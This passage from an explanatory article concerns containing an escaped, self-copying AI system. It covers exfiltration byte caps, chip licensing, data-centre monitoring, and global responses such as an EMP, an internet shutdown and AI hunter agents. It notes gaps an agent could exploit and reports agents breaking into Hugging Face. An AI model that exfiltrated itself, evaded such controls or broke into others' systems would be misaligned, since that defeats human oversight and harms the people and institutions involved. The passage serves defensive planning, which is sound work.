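A search with a 95 per cent chance of finding each copy of an agent would have about a 36 per cent chance of finding them all if there were 20, and less than a 1 per cent chance if there were 100. Any copy it missed could make more.

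It is therefore much easier to stop a model from leaving than to find it afterwards, and a very simple watchdog could help. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. Over a connection that carries a gigabit per second, they could leave the building in a little over two hours. If a device on the only route out counted the bytes leaving and capped them at 10 gigabytes a day, the transfer would take 100 days. The developer would need another, closely guarded way to move weights to its own data centres, and the cap would be useless if an agent found a way around it.

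An agent can also do harm elsewhere without copying itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A byte limit that stops a terabyte of weights from leaving would still let through a stolen password of a few dozen bytes.

Chip licensing would stop a hidden copy running on a licensed chip when the chip's allowance ran out, even if nobody knew where the copy was. But the issuer would have to withhold licences from every chip that might be running it, and without further information this could mean every chip in the world. A copy on older chips that don't need a licence would keep running.

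Authorities could narrow the search by preparing for it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends tracking AI hardware and deciding which data centres are large enough to need monitoring. It also recommends defining which model abilities, such as replicating on its own, would trigger a required response. Possible controls at the data centre include chip kill switches, limits on the connections between chips, and methods of classifying what the chips are doing. Authorities can keep a register of large data centres without understanding AI, but they would need to understand a good deal about it to tell whether one of those centres is running an escaped model among thousands of legitimate jobs.

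### Stopping a system everywhere

Vermeer told Hall that local cutoffs might be enough for the kinds of incidents seen so far, and that existing security tools could contain a system if the defenders knew where it was running. RAND published a 2025 study by Vermeer of three global responses to a worst case in which defenders don't know where the system is: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the internet, and sending out specialised AI to hunt the rogue system.

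A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power grids and electronics over a very wide area. In 1962 an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. A government could try to shut down a rogue AI system this way without knowing which building held it, but the pulse would also cut power to hospitals, water pumps and food suppliers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. The system might also survive if its data centre was well shielded and had its own generators.

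Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but no single party can do it. Tens of thousands of networks make up the internet, with separate owners in nearly every country, and most of them would have to cooperate. Payments, deliveries and emergency services would suffer, and the people fighting the rogue system would lose their main way of coordinating. Copies of the system would keep running wherever they had power, and could resume contact when the networks came back. If their chips needed licences delivered online, the shutdown would eventually stop those chips, along with every other chip that could not get its licence another way.

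Using other AI to hunt the system could cause much less disruption if it worked. Hall describes these "hunter/killer" agents as far more speculative than ordinary security tools. They would have to recognise copies that were trying to hide, enter other people's computers and disable the copies faster than new ones appeared. Because a fixed rule could not do this, the hunters would probably need to be about as capable as the system they were hunting, and their owners would then need a reliable way to stop them.
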